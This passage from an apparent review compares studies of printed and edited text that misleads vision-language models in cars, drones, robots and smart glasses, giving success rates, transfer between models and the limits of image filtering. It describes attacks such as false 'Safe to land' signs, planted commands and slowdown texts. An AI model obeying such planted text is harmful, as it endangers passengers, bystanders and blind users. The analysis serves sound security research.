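| "The exit is on the left, although a notice points right." | Success | Failure |
| "The exit is on the left." | Failure | Failure |

The attribution rule rightly excludes the third answer, in which the model resisted the attack, but it may be too strict about the second. A blind person who is told that, according to a notice, the exit is to the right may well turn right anyway, despite knowing the source of the claim. Neither rule measures how often a person would go the wrong way.

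The different rules for counting an attack as successful probably don't explain the whole gap. The smart-glasses tasks included false statements about hazards and hostile descriptions of people, which a model may avoid for other reasons. Letter size and camera also differed. Scoring the same saved answers by both rules would show how much the rule matters, without new photographs.

The two distance curves are also hard to compare. Between 1 and 2 metres, GPT-4o's vulnerability barely fell in one study but mostly disappeared in the other. Both results could be right if the other study used smaller letters or a wider lens, bringing the text closer to the limit of legibility. Reporting letter height in pixels would make such curves comparable.

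### Moving cameras, rain and glare

A vehicle usually acts on many pictures of a sign, taken as it approaches, and the risk depends on how it combines them. The following calculation uses the success rates for GPT-4o in PPIA's distance test. It assumes one picture at each metre from 5 metres down to 1 and treats the five results as independent.

| When the vehicle adopts the attacker's answer | Chance of success |
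|---|---|
| The first picture, at 5 m, gives it | 36% |
| All five pictures give it | 17% |
| At least three of the five give it | 92% |
| Any one of the five gives it | Over 99% |

The same sign and model can thus produce anything from a small risk to near certainty. In real footage, a model that misreads a sign in one frame will often misread it in the next, so the frames are not independent and the four results are closer together. The comparison still shows why the success rate per frame is not the risk per journey. Eykholt and colleagues raised this point about stickers in 2017. They expected a vehicle to classify only some frames and take a majority vote, so they sampled every tenth frame of their drive-by videos.

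Fewer tests have covered readable text in motion. PPIA used a vehicle moving over rough ground, but it reports rates for each level of blur, not for the vehicle's whole approach to the text. CHAI's printed signs also worked on a small robot car under varied lighting and positions, but the results were pooled, so they don't show the separate effect of either.

Weather is almost untested. CHAI simulated rain by applying a digital filter to finished images, which leaves out drops on the lens, wet paper and reflections from the road. None of these studies measured the effect of glare or headlights on readable signs.

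Glare could matter more than darkness. Stray light from a low sun or an oncoming car adds equally to the ink and the paper instead of dimming both in proportion. If it adds as much light as the white paper itself reflects, the contrast in the earlier example falls from 0.88 to

(0.80 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.05 + 1.60) = 0.31.

Halving the contrast did little harm to the large, sharp text that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested. Low sun reduces contrast more than that, and drivers usually encounter it while moving, which can also blur the text.

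## Transfer from edited images to photographs and between models

Most tests of misleading text use edited images, because adding words with software is much faster than printing and hanging signs. The results apply to real streets only if printed text has a similar effect. Similarly, a result on GPT-4o applies to another model only if that model reacts to the same words. Researchers call both of these "transfer", but one can fail without the other. For example, a text might mislead every model in edited images but none in photographs, or it might work equally well in both but only against one model.

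### Handwritten words and digital copies

*SCAM*, whose journal version Westerhoff and colleagues published in March 2026, compares real and digital text most directly. Nine people took its 1,162 photographs on nine different phones. The photographs show 660 kinds of object beside sticky notes with 206 different attack words. The researchers covered the handwriting to make control images, then typed the same word back onto each covered note in a standard font, matching the colour of the original ink. The handwritten and digital attacks therefore share the same object, paper, camera and light, and differ only in their lettering.

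The digital lettering cut the accuracy of the 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 26 for the handwriting. OpenAI's ViT-B-32, for example, picked the right object in 61% of the photographs with handwriting and 34% of those with digital lettering. The synthetic attacks were clearly more effective against these models, although Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are just as effective as real ones. A clean font is presumably easier to read than nine people's handwriting.

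Two averages can also match even when the errors occur on different pictures, so the researchers compared the outcomes picture by picture. The table gives the average number of photographs per model. The first column of numbers covers only CLIP-type models that were right more than 90% of the time without attack words, and the second covers larger models that generate text.

| Which version misled the model | CLIP-type models | Larger models |
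|---|---|---|
| Both | 341 | 201 |
| Neither | 648 | 741 |
| Only the digital lettering | 154 | 96 |
| Only the handwriting | 18 | 124 |

The digital and handwritten versions had the same outcome for 85% of the photographs with CLIP-type models and 81% with larger models. Unrelated outcomes would have matched for roughly 53% and 61%, so the digital copies have predictive value. But in both groups, about a third of the attacks that succeeded digitally failed when the word was handwritten. A digital test of this kind is a fairly good guide to how often a model will make mistakes, but a poorer guide to whether a particular sign will work.

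This agreement is also limited, because the digital letters were on a real note that someone had photographed close to the object. The comparison therefore can't show whether text pasted onto a wall in an image predicts the effect of a printed sign across a room. Distance probably matters, because the models were more accurate on *SCAM* when the note took up less of the picture.

### When photographs give lower rates

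The smart-glasses study by Li and colleagues points to a much larger gap between edited images and photographs, while the PPIA tests by Ling and colleagues show almost none. The PPIA rates below are averages over the six models used in both simulated and real navigation.

| Test | Edited or simulated | Photographed |
|---|---|---|
| *SCAM*, CLIP-type models | 43% misled | 31% misled |
| *SCAM*, larger models | 26% misled | 28% misled |
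| PPIA, navigation | 94% in the city, 89% indoors | 93.5% |
| Smart glasses, highest rates in the abstract | 96% | 60% |

The drop from 96% to 60% is hard to interpret. The study's table lists several rates of 100% for photographs, so the 60% must be some kind of average. Li and colleagues give the digital rates only in a chart, and the two maximum rates may come from different models or tasks. But they say that the models most vulnerable to edited images were also the most vulnerable to photographs, so the digital test may have ranked the models correctly while overstating how often the attack would succeed.

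The two halves of that study differed in several ways. The edited images came from public collections and web searches, and the photographs from the researchers' own indoor scenes. The digital screening put the text flat below the picture, whereas the photographed text was on real surfaces up to 2.5 metres away. Some of the physical texts were also in Chinese or German.

The tasks also differed from those in *SCAM*, where the model only has to choose between two words, one of which is on the note. For the smart-glasses attack to succeed, the model usually has to read a whole sentence and then state something false in its own words, without attributing the claim to the sign. Longer text leaves more room for reading errors that can spoil the attack, and such errors become more likely at a distance.

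PPIA's high physical rate fits this explanation, since its text was mostly large and close to the camera. But none of the three studies isolates the effect of printing. A better test would repeat *SCAM*'s method at several distances. Researchers could photograph a blank sheet at 1, 2 and 4 metres, digitally add text with the right size and slant, and compare each edited image with a photograph of the same text in print.

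### Why readable text carries over between models

An attacker who has one model's weights can compute a pixel pattern that fools it, but the pattern often fails on other models. Suppose that a small change δᵢ to pixel i alters a model's error by about gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ comes from the model's weights. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the error of model A. If all the gᵢ have the same size in both models, and the models agree on the direction for a share a of the pixels, then

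effect on model B = (2a − 1) × effect on model A.

Model B shows only a tenth of the effect with agreement on 55% of the pixels, and no effect with agreement on half of them.

Attacks that use readable text can transfer between models without this kind of agreement. Two models with different weights can both connect the written word "grapefruit" with the fruit, because both learned to read. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, give another reason, which is that training uses the same next-word objective with or without an image, and this blurs the boundary between image vectors and words. Words in a picture can then match up with the user's question much as typed words would.

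They tested this on four open models of the time, using over 300 questions about 100 images from a driving simulator. LLaVA wrote most of the false answers, and a program added them to the images. The table shows how often each model's answer to a counting question still matched the answer expected without the attack.

| Model | Text answers one question falsely | Text answers several questions falsely |
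|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 40.0% | 4.0% |
| Imp | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| VILA | 46.5% | 3.0% |

The text LLaVA wrote worked about as well on the other three models as on LLaVA itself. This is expected if the effect comes from the meaning of the words, because LLaVA only phrased the false answers and nobody tuned them to its weights.

Chung and colleagues also compared text with pixel patterns computed on two other models, apparently using Qwen-VL as the target. Text transferred well in this test, but it beat the pixel patterns only when it combined several false answers with extra keywords. The combined text left 7% of the answers unchanged, while the pixel patterns left 37% and 35%. A single false answer left 40% unchanged, which is slightly worse for the attacker than the pixel patterns.

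Longer answers were harder to change. On 1,000 questions about real traffic scenes, between 32% (Qwen-VL) and 52% (Imp) of the answers still matched. These images were all edited too, and Chung and colleagues describe their few semi-realistic examples as toy experiments. The study is good early evidence that attacks transfer between models, but it provides little evidence about printed signs.

Models may also share this weakness because they share training data. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders of the same design trained on different selections from one pool of web images. Accuracy on the handwritten notes was 89% with the unfiltered pool and 71% when the dataset's builders had kept only image-caption pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored as good matches. That CLIP model is itself easily misled by text, and it probably gave higher scores to images with their captions written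 in them. A new encoder can apparently acquire the weakness through such filtering, without inheriting any weights.

Attacks transfer less well between models that do not share a skill. In one of PPIA's tests, all six models followed English commands at least 85% of the time. When the text was in Chinese, French or Spanish, the rate for Llama 3.2 90B fell from 92% to between 12% and 18%, a far steeper drop than GPT-4o's. The surface also mattered, as Llama followed text on a screen in 5% of trials, while each of the other five models did so in 98%.

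### Large and small models in front of the same signs

The smart-glasses study found wide differences between model families. The table gives each model's average attack success rate over the six tasks, in bright light and within 2 metres.

| Family | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 30B: 35% | 235B: 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B: 7% | 72B: 38% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini: 11% | GPT-4o: 28% |
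| Llama | 3.2 11B: 7% | 4 Scout: 26% |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 7% | Sonnet 4: 15% |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash: 52% | 3 Flash: 36% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. The Qwen and GPT-4o rows support this best, because each compares models of one generation. Each average seems to cover about 156 photographs, so gaps of 17 points or more are unlikely to be chance. The Llama and Claude rows show the same trend but compare models from different generations. The Gemini row can't show an effect of size, since Google hasn't published the size of either model, although Li and colleagues name both among their most vulnerable.

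Size also can't explain the differences between families. Qwen3-VL-30B was misled more often than GPT-4o, and five times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5.

*SCAM* seems to show the opposite, that the larger model is more robust. Handwritten notes lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 3, whereas in the smart-glasses photographs GPT-4o was misled more than twice as often as GPT-4o mini. The most likely reason is that the attacks differ. A sticky note puts a false label on an object in plain view, and a stronger model may be better at telling the word from the object. Most of the smart-glasses texts were commands, which work only if the model reads a sentence at a distance and follows it, and a stronger model is probably better at both.

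Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models behind the encoder reduce vulnerability, but they state this more firmly than their results allow. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size. The LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did equally well, and only the one with 34 billion did better. That model also appears to use a different language model, Yi, so its advantage may have nothing to do with size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, accuracy with the notes was 58% at 4 billion parameters, 52% at 12 billion and 82% at 27 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, reached only 71%.

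Choosing a robust encoder doesn't guarantee a robust model either. The researchers trained a small LLaVA with an encoder that had lost only 25 points to the notes by itself, compared with 65 for the usual encoder. The new LLaVA still lost 44 points, and the original lost 42. This was a single attempt without tuning, and the new model was also worse at most other tasks.

### Whether better readers are easier to mislead

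A sign's wording can't mislead a model that can't read it. *SCAM* illustrates this with four encoders trained on increasing amounts of unfiltered data from the same source.

| Training examples | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy with handwriting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 74.7% | 74.3% | −0.4 points |
| 128 million | 88.1% | 89.8% | +1.7 points |
| 1 billion | 98.0% | 88.7% | −9.3 points |
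| 13 billion | 99.5% | 74.7% | −24.8 points |

The two encoders with the least training were the worst at recognising objects, yet the notes had almost no effect on them, probably because they had not learned to read. The encoders also differed in design, so the amount of training data may not be the whole cause. At least 13 of the 99 models were about as insensitive as these two, so the 26-point average understates the effect on competent encoders.

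Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, found a similar pattern with false commands. They added a strip of text to each of 500 images, telling the model to drop the user's task and do another one. GPT-4V did the new task correctly in 15.8% of cases, Gemini 1.0 Pro in 6.6%, and three weaker models in less than 2%. Across the five models, the correlation between attack success and reading accuracy was 0.861.

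Five models are too few to estimate that number precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.99. The measure also understates how often less capable models switch tasks, because an attack counted only if the model completed the new task correctly. InstructBLIP switched tasks in 4.4% of cases but got fewer than half of them right, so the attack success rate was 1.8%.

Kimura and colleagues also gave the models the same commands as typed text. GPT-4V followed these much more readily than the commands in images, although it could read the images well. Balakrishnan and colleagues found a similar gap with harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with 36% of typed requests and 8% of those in images, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 47% and 22%. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL-4B complied at about the same rate either way. Something other than reading ability must make GPT-4o and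 Claude more cautious about text in images.

A simple way to separate these causes is to write

attack success rate = r × c,

where r is the share of trials in which the model reads the text correctly, and c is the share of those in which it then relies on the text. Here are three invented models facing the same false command.

| Model | Reads it (r) | Then follows it (c) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
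| Poor reader | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Good reader | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Good reader trained to ignore such commands | 98% | 5% | 5% |

Someone who compares only the first two models will conclude that better reading makes a model easier to mislead, but comparing only the last two leads to the opposite conclusion. The older models that Kimura and colleagues tested may have differed mostly in r, whereas the leading models of 2026 probably differ more in c.

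Training a model to follow instructions tends to raise c, because the model may also follow instructions on a poster. Training against prompt injection should lower c. Neither kind of training needs to change how well the model reads, and a company can apply both to the same model, so neither size nor reading scores will reliably predict vulnerability. The copying test suggested above for oblique views would measure r, but none of these studies ran it on the photographs used for the attack.

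Results for typed and on-screen attacks suggest that training matters too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested models with up to 100 very strong attacks. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases, while rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. All three models read text well, so reading ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

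A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6%. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, which a single average rate does not show.

Anthropic also measured attacks on models that control a web browser. When the models had no added safeguards, its adaptive attacker succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against Sonnet 4.5, 12.0% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5, the largest of the three, was the hardest to mislead, which is the opposite of the pattern in the smart-glasses study.

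### Models without a physical test

The newest models in these photographic tests are Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL. No published test with photographed signs appears to include GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or any later model from OpenAI or Anthropic, or any Google model later than Gemini 3 Flash. İncidelen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but only on whether they could read overlaid text in generated images.

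Published prompt-injection results for newer models are encouraging, but they cover channels other than text in physical scenes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own account of Opus 5 places prompt injection under agentic safety, alongside misuse of coding and computer-use agents.

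TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools or outside content. A sign in front of a camera is also outside content, so the higher rates are probably more relevant, although they don't measure the effect of signs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

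Resistance to commands on web pages may well carry over to commands on walls, because in both cases the model has to recognise that the text doesn't come from its user. It is less likely to help against false labels. A sign reading "Safe to land" on a crowded roof contains no command, so a model that ignores every command in its surroundings may still treat it as true.

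## From a wrong answer to a wrong physical action

Nearly all the success rates discussed so far are based on a model's answers. Whether a vehicle or robot moves after the model answers "proceed" depends on the software and sensors between the answer and the motors.

### The steps between a sign and a movement

Suppose a delivery robot is driving down a corridor towards a parked trolley that carries a misleading sign. The robot's perception system turns the camera image into a description of the scene, including the words on the sign. Many robots store this description in a map and keep using it after the camera turns away. A planner decides what to do next, such as stopping or going round the trolley, and a controller turns that decision into wheel speeds. Some robots also have an independent safety check, such as a laser scanner that cuts the motors whenever something is within half a metre,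 whatever the planner has decided.

A vision-language model can do the perceiving, the planning or both. If a sign makes it answer wrongly in a share a of cases, and later steps correct a share c of those wrong answers, the machine does the wrong thing in

a × (1 − c)

of cases. With a = 88% and no correction, the robot drives into the trolley 88% of the time. With a scanner that catches 95% of these errors, it does so 4.4% of the time. But c depends on what the attacker wants. The same scanner is useless against a sign that sends the robot down the wrong corridor, because the wrong corridor is clear.

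Four tests follow a sign beyond a single answer, or at least into a robot's camera:

| Test | Sign and camera | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, small car | Real | Commands to proceed |
| CHAI, drone | Simulated | Landings on the wrong roof |
| Household robot | Simulated | Wrong objects picked up |
| Slowdown text | Real, in one fixed scene | Response time |

None of the studies describes an independent check that could have overruled the model, so they provide evidence about a but very little about c.

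### A small car that should have stopped

Burbano and colleagues used a small research car with a front camera. They parked a second robotic vehicle directly ahead of it, so the correct command was to stop. The attack was meant to make the model output "proceed" instead. They ran CHAI's search on photographs of the setting, printed the resulting signs, and put them on the parked vehicle or beside the route. They then gave the models pictures from the car's camera, taken in varied light and with the parked vehicle in different positions.

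| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign at the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% (± 6.72) | 87.76% (± 11.61) | 92.50% (± 3.66) |
| InternVL | 17.40% (± 12.55) | 54.29% (± 17.71) | 42.14% (± 17.64) |

The sign has a very large effect on GPT-4o in both positions, and the difference between the positions is within the spread. InternVL's result is weaker, because the 25-point effect of the sign at the side is not much larger than the spread on either rate. If that sign never prevented an error, it changed about 30% of the commands that would otherwise have been right.

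For the pictures without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs. *SCAM* used a stricter control, keeping the note and covering only the writing. The presence of blank paper is very unlikely to explain GPT-4o's 83-point rise, but it might explain some of InternVL's.

The paper also doesn't report how many of these commands led to collisions. It defines success as a command that makes the car move forward and collide, but it describes the evaluation in terms of photographs. UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, says that the car drove autonomously through the corridors of an engineering building and that the signs overrode its navigation. So the attack apparently worked on the moving car, but the percentages are best read as rates of wrong commands.

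In one explanation from the trial, GPT-4o described the vehicle in front and the sign on it, and included the risk that moving forward could mean hitting walls or objects. It then output an instruction to proceed because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". The explanation already contained a reason to stop, but the model gave more weight to the sign.

However, a model's stated reasons do not always show what changed its answer. In one of the DriveLM examples, an attack sign made GPT-4o turn left across a crossing with pedestrians on it. GPT-4o's explanation cited the traffic signal and the road markings but did not mention the sign. An engineer who had only that explanation would look for a fault in how the model reads traffic lights.

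### A drone that acts on its own answers

In a closed-loop test, each decision affects what the camera sees next. Burbano and colleagues ran one in AirSim, a drone simulator, with two neighbouring roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. With a "Safe to land" sign on the debris-covered roof and the same flight path, it went to that roof in 92% of runs, although the height, angle and light kept changing.

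The task was to choose a roof where the drone could land without hitting people or obstacles. The model's answer described the safe roof as apparently empty but ranked it below the other roof because it had no sign giving a clear indication of safety.

As the drone descends in a closed loop, the debris gets easier to see, but the sign also gets easier to read, and the model still followed the sign in most runs. The 92% is higher than the 71% for GPT-4o on new still images, but the closed loop may not be the reason, because those images had a crowd on the roof instead of debris. The researchers also replayed one flight path over one pair of roofs, so the runs were much more alike than 100 landings in 100 places would be. A downward-facing laser scanner might have detected the debris, but the description of the test doesn't mention one.

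### A household robot that keeps the label

In the household study of May 2026, Iranmanesh and Liu traced the effect of a false label through to what a robot grasps, but only in simulation. The robot has to find an object, pick it up, carry it to another piece of furniture and put it down. The attacker writes the requested object's name on a sticker and puts the sticker on a surface along the robot's route, closer to the start than the real object.

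A detector called DETIC first outlines each object. CLIP then compares each outlined region with the name of the requested object. The object with the highest cosine similarity becomes the target if it scores above 0.28, regardless of the label DETIC gave it. In scenes without stickers, the requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, a sticker naming the requested object scores in the same range as the object itself, so no threshold could separate the two.

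The robot writes the result into a three-dimensional map of labelled 5-centimetre cubes. Its planner then uses the map, and nothing checks the label again. In several runs the robot registered the sticker early, explored elsewhere for some seconds, and came back to pick it up at the stored coordinates.

A map like this can turn an occasional mistake into a likely one. Suppose that a sticker has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold at each look, and that the looks are independent. A robot that decides from one fresh look is misled 10% of the time. A robot that stores the first crossing and never revisits it is misled after ten looks with a probability of

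1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Memory had the opposite effect in the commercial sign-recognition systems discussed earlier. It probably protected cars from attacks that hid a real sign for a few frames, because it preserves whatever the system first accepted, whether true or false.

It is uncertain, though, how much persistence contributed to these results. The robot saw the sticker again when it picked the object, so a robot with no memory might have made the same mistake. Removing the sticker after the robot's first look would separate the effect of memory from the effect of seeing the sticker again.

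The 67.8% success rate is 40 of the 59 episodes that the researchers kept from the original 1,199. Without any attack, the robot completed the whole task in 10 of the 59 and failed only at putting the object down in the other 49. It never found the object in 860 of the 1,199. Iranmanesh and Liu call 67.8% an exact figure because they used every eligible episode. It is exact for this set, but as an estimate for other homes it rests on a sample of 59, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 78%.

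In 37 of the 40 successes, the "wrong object" was the sticker itself. The simulator doesn't model contact and lets the robot pick up anything close enough, but a real gripper might well fail to peel a flat sticker off a table. In the other three cases, which are more worrying, the sticker was half hidden behind another object. CLIP read the word in the background, and the robot picked up the object in front, which was a knife each time. The robot delivered the wrong object in seven of the 40 successes. In the other 33, it carried the object across the home but failed to put it down, as it had also failed to do with the right object.

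The largest limit on this study is that the researchers built the weakness into the robot. The original software uses only DETIC to name objects, and they say that DETIC is not vulnerable to written words, so the attack would have failed. They added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it, and confirmed that stickers also mislead EmbCLIP, a navigation system built by another group. This reasonably supports the claim that a robot with CLIP can misread a sticker. The evidence for what the robot does after misreading it is much weaker, because the researchers themselves wrote the rule that lets one look overrule the detector. The 67.8% is a failure rate for their modified robot, not for household robots in general or for this robot as its developers released it.

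### Text that costs time

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, by Qiang Han, Jie Wu and Bo Chen of Michigan Technological University, measures how much a sign can delay a model by making it write out long reasoning before it answers. Response time grows roughly in line with output length. The most effective texts combined an invented dilemma with demands for analysis, which the model then tried to reconcile with the road scene.

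The researchers added four such texts to 3,000 road photographs, then printed one of the texts as an A3 sign and put it about 1.9 metres from a robot's camera in an office. The table shows how many times longer the models took with the text than without it.

| Model | Edited photographs | Printed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.81 to 3.11 | 2.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.25 to 6.96 | 2.03 |

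Gemma's higher numbers on edited images are expected, because the researchers had used Gemma to design the texts. On a subset of 100 images, a long unrelated paragraph left response times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal, so the amount of text was not the cause of the slowdown. The results with printed signs come from one motionless scene with three repetitions. They establish that a printed sign can slow a model down, but give little evidence of how often or by how much.

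In one example, the model took 8.2 seconds to answer with the unrelated paragraph in view and 47.7 seconds with the attack text. A robot at walking pace (1.4 metres per second) would cover 11 metres in the first case and 67 in the second. Even 11 metres is too far to travel between steering decisions, so a model this slow is only suitable for decisions that can wait. A robot that stands still until the answer arrives only loses time, but one that keeps following its last command may pass the point where the answer mattered. The study measured response times but not movement, so it doesn't show which would happen. A simple time limit would cap the delay.

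### What deployed cars do with a language model

In CHAI's test systems, the model's answer determines the action. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its cars work differently. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the vision-language model supplies "hints" and is too slow for real-time control. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The vision-language model runs alongside it, using only camera images. A third component uses the output of both to produce a path, and a separate layer checks that path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

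A sign that told such a car to drive through pedestrians would have to outweigh the lidar data and then get past the final check. That seems far harder than misleading GPT-4o in a corridor, although no published test has tried it. But in Waymo's own example of the language model's use, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the model's signal can make the car turn round or take another route even though the lanes may be physically clear. A false notice about a closed road could plausibly do the same, because lidar cannot show whether a road is closed, and a safe, legal detour should pass a check for collisions and traffic offences. The likely harm would be a delay or a car led to the wrong place.

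Other companies give the learned system a larger role. NVIDIA says that its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses end-to-end AI, a network trained to go from sensor data to driving decisions, for the core driving, with a conventional safety system running in parallel. For the new S-Class, NVIDIA puts Alpamayo, a model that reasons step by step in words, at the core, also alongside conventional systems. *VLADriveBench* (2026) explains that Alpamayo uses both the image features and the written reasoning to generate the car's path. If the model misreads a sign, its reasoning could therefore favor one path while the image features of an obstacle favor another. Nobody seems to have published results on which has more influence when the sign is an attack.

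Tesla relies on cameras. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Tesla and its competitor Wayve as favouring a single end-to-end network, and argues that Waymo's system would look much like theirs without the part that combines sensor data. AMCI Testing (2026), a car-testing firm, notes that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is still a Level 2 system. A human driver must therefore watch the road, and is the independent check on the system. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports that the new version aims to recognise road signs better, monitors drivers' attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles, and shares its visual encoder with Tesla's robotaxi and humanoid robot. These sources don't establish that a Tesla would obey a planted sentence, but the question is worth testing because a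 weakness in a shared encoder could appear in all three products.

### What the industry and the researchers say

In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) asked people in the industry about CHAI. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, replied that such an attack would matter only if a car "solely relied" on one vision-language-action model for sensing and control. Mobileye combines several models with mathematical safety rules, and its system can decide questions such as whether to brake by a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar. The company also collects data from many cars, so its system can give less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said that no vision-language model yet controls a production car on its own.

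These are good answers to the crossing attack, where radar and lidar can detect the people in the way. They are less convincing for signs that give false rules or routes. Only the camera can read, so radar and lidar can't check the text. A genuine sign that a road crew has just put up is also new, so newness doesn't show that a sign is fake. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. This gives some support to the worry, though he is also describing his competitors.

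The researchers' claim is fairly modest. Burbano told UC Santa Cruz that an attack that works in the physical world "could be a real threat", and his colleague Alvaro Cardenas said the aim was to find such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In Ismail's report, Rafay Baloch, founder of the security firm RedSec Labs, called the work "a wake-up call, not a crisis", which seems about right for cars.

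Small drones and robots may be more exposed. Burbano and colleagues chose off-the-shelf models partly because several commercial controllers can run them, and a low-cost machine may have no lidar or other system to check the model's answer. With smart glasses, the wearer decides whether to act on the answer. In Li and colleagues' tests on edited images, attacks succeeded most often on tasks that called for a judgement or practical guidance, such as which way to go. A sighted wearer can check the directions by looking around before setting off, but a blind wearer may have no quick way to check them.

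Neither these studies nor Ismail's report documents a real case in which planted text redirected a deployed vehicle, drone or robot. This is somewhat reassuring, but such an attack would be easy to miss. It would look like an ordinary mistake, and nobody would know that the text had caused it unless someone had kept the camera images and checked the signs in them.

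## What filtering the image beforehand can and cannot stop

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the picture before the model receives it. Such a preprocessing defence might compress, shrink or blur the image, or find the text with OCR and cover it. This works with any model, including one that a company offers only over the internet. The case against relying on it has four premises:

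1. Compression, resizing, noise and mild blur remove fragile pixel patterns, but readable text is not fragile.
2. A change strong enough to make attack text unreadable also makes genuine signs unreadable.
3. Whether a label is false depends on the scene, so the text alone cannot reveal it.
4. An attacker who knows the filter can reword the sign to get past it.

Even if all four hold, a filter may still stop many attacks, and some filters have done well in tests.

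### Mild changes to the whole picture

Mild changes to an image do stop some pixel attacks. *MissClick* (2026) tests pixel patterns that make a model click in the wrong place on a computer screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut their success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. The attacker had not planned for either change, though, and *MissClick* warns that the results don't apply to an attacker who had. Compression also lowered the first model's accuracy from 84.20% to 79.25% when there was no attack.

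The table compares these patterns with the harmful requests that Balakrishnan and colleagues drew as text in images. The blur width is the standard deviation of the blur in pixels, which measures how far the blur spreads each point.

| Attack | Blur width | Success without blur | Success with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern, OS-Atlas | 1 | 75.1% | Below 21% |
| Pixel pattern, UGround | 1 | 72.9% | Below 17% |
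| Written request, Mistral Large 3 | 2 | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Written request, Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 74.5% | 26.7% |
| Written request, Qwen3-VL-4B | 2 | 43.4% | 38.3% |
| Written request, Qwen3-VL-4B | 5 | 43.4% | 25.2% |

A blur twice as wide as the one that stopped most of the pixel patterns had little effect on the written requests. This comparison is rough because the images and models differ. Noise and lower contrast had little effect by themselves, but together with blur they cut Mistral's rate to 44.6%.

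For false labels, the best measurement comes from Lu and colleagues' experiment on 600 attacked images. The models' average accuracy fell from 88.92% without the attack text to 57.08% with it. Changing the text's appearance raised accuracy to 64.64%, recovering 24% of the loss. Accuracy rose to 86.57% when the text's meaning was changed or removed, which recovered 93%. The changes in appearance were mild (the rotation was only 6 degrees), but a filter would also have to be mild to keep genuine text readable.

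These studies therefore support the first premise well for blur, noise and contrast, but none of them tested JPEG compression on attack text. Compression probably does little to large letters, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Making all the text unreadable

A stronger blur works, but it affects every word in the picture. The test by Balakrishnan and colleagues used 20-pixel type. The blur that did serious damage was a quarter of the type size, and the nearly harmless one was a tenth. If the effect depends on this ratio, attack text in 60-pixel type would need a blur about 15 pixels wide, which would make a street name in 20-pixel type unreadable. An attacker can make the letters as large as those on nearby genuine signs, or larger.

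The second premise is not strictly true, because a change can erase one text and spare another, as shrinking did with the letters that İncidelen and colleagues overlaid. But what survived depended on the style of the lettering, so a filter of this kind cannot selectively preserve the honest text.

Masking has the advantage of leaving the rest of the picture sharp. Ling and colleagues compared two kinds of masking with two kinds of instruction as defences against PPIA's printed commands:

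| | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with OCR | Cover all text found | Cover only listed keywords |
| Instruction to the model | Ignore all text in the surroundings | Ignore only text that is harmful or irrelevant to the task |

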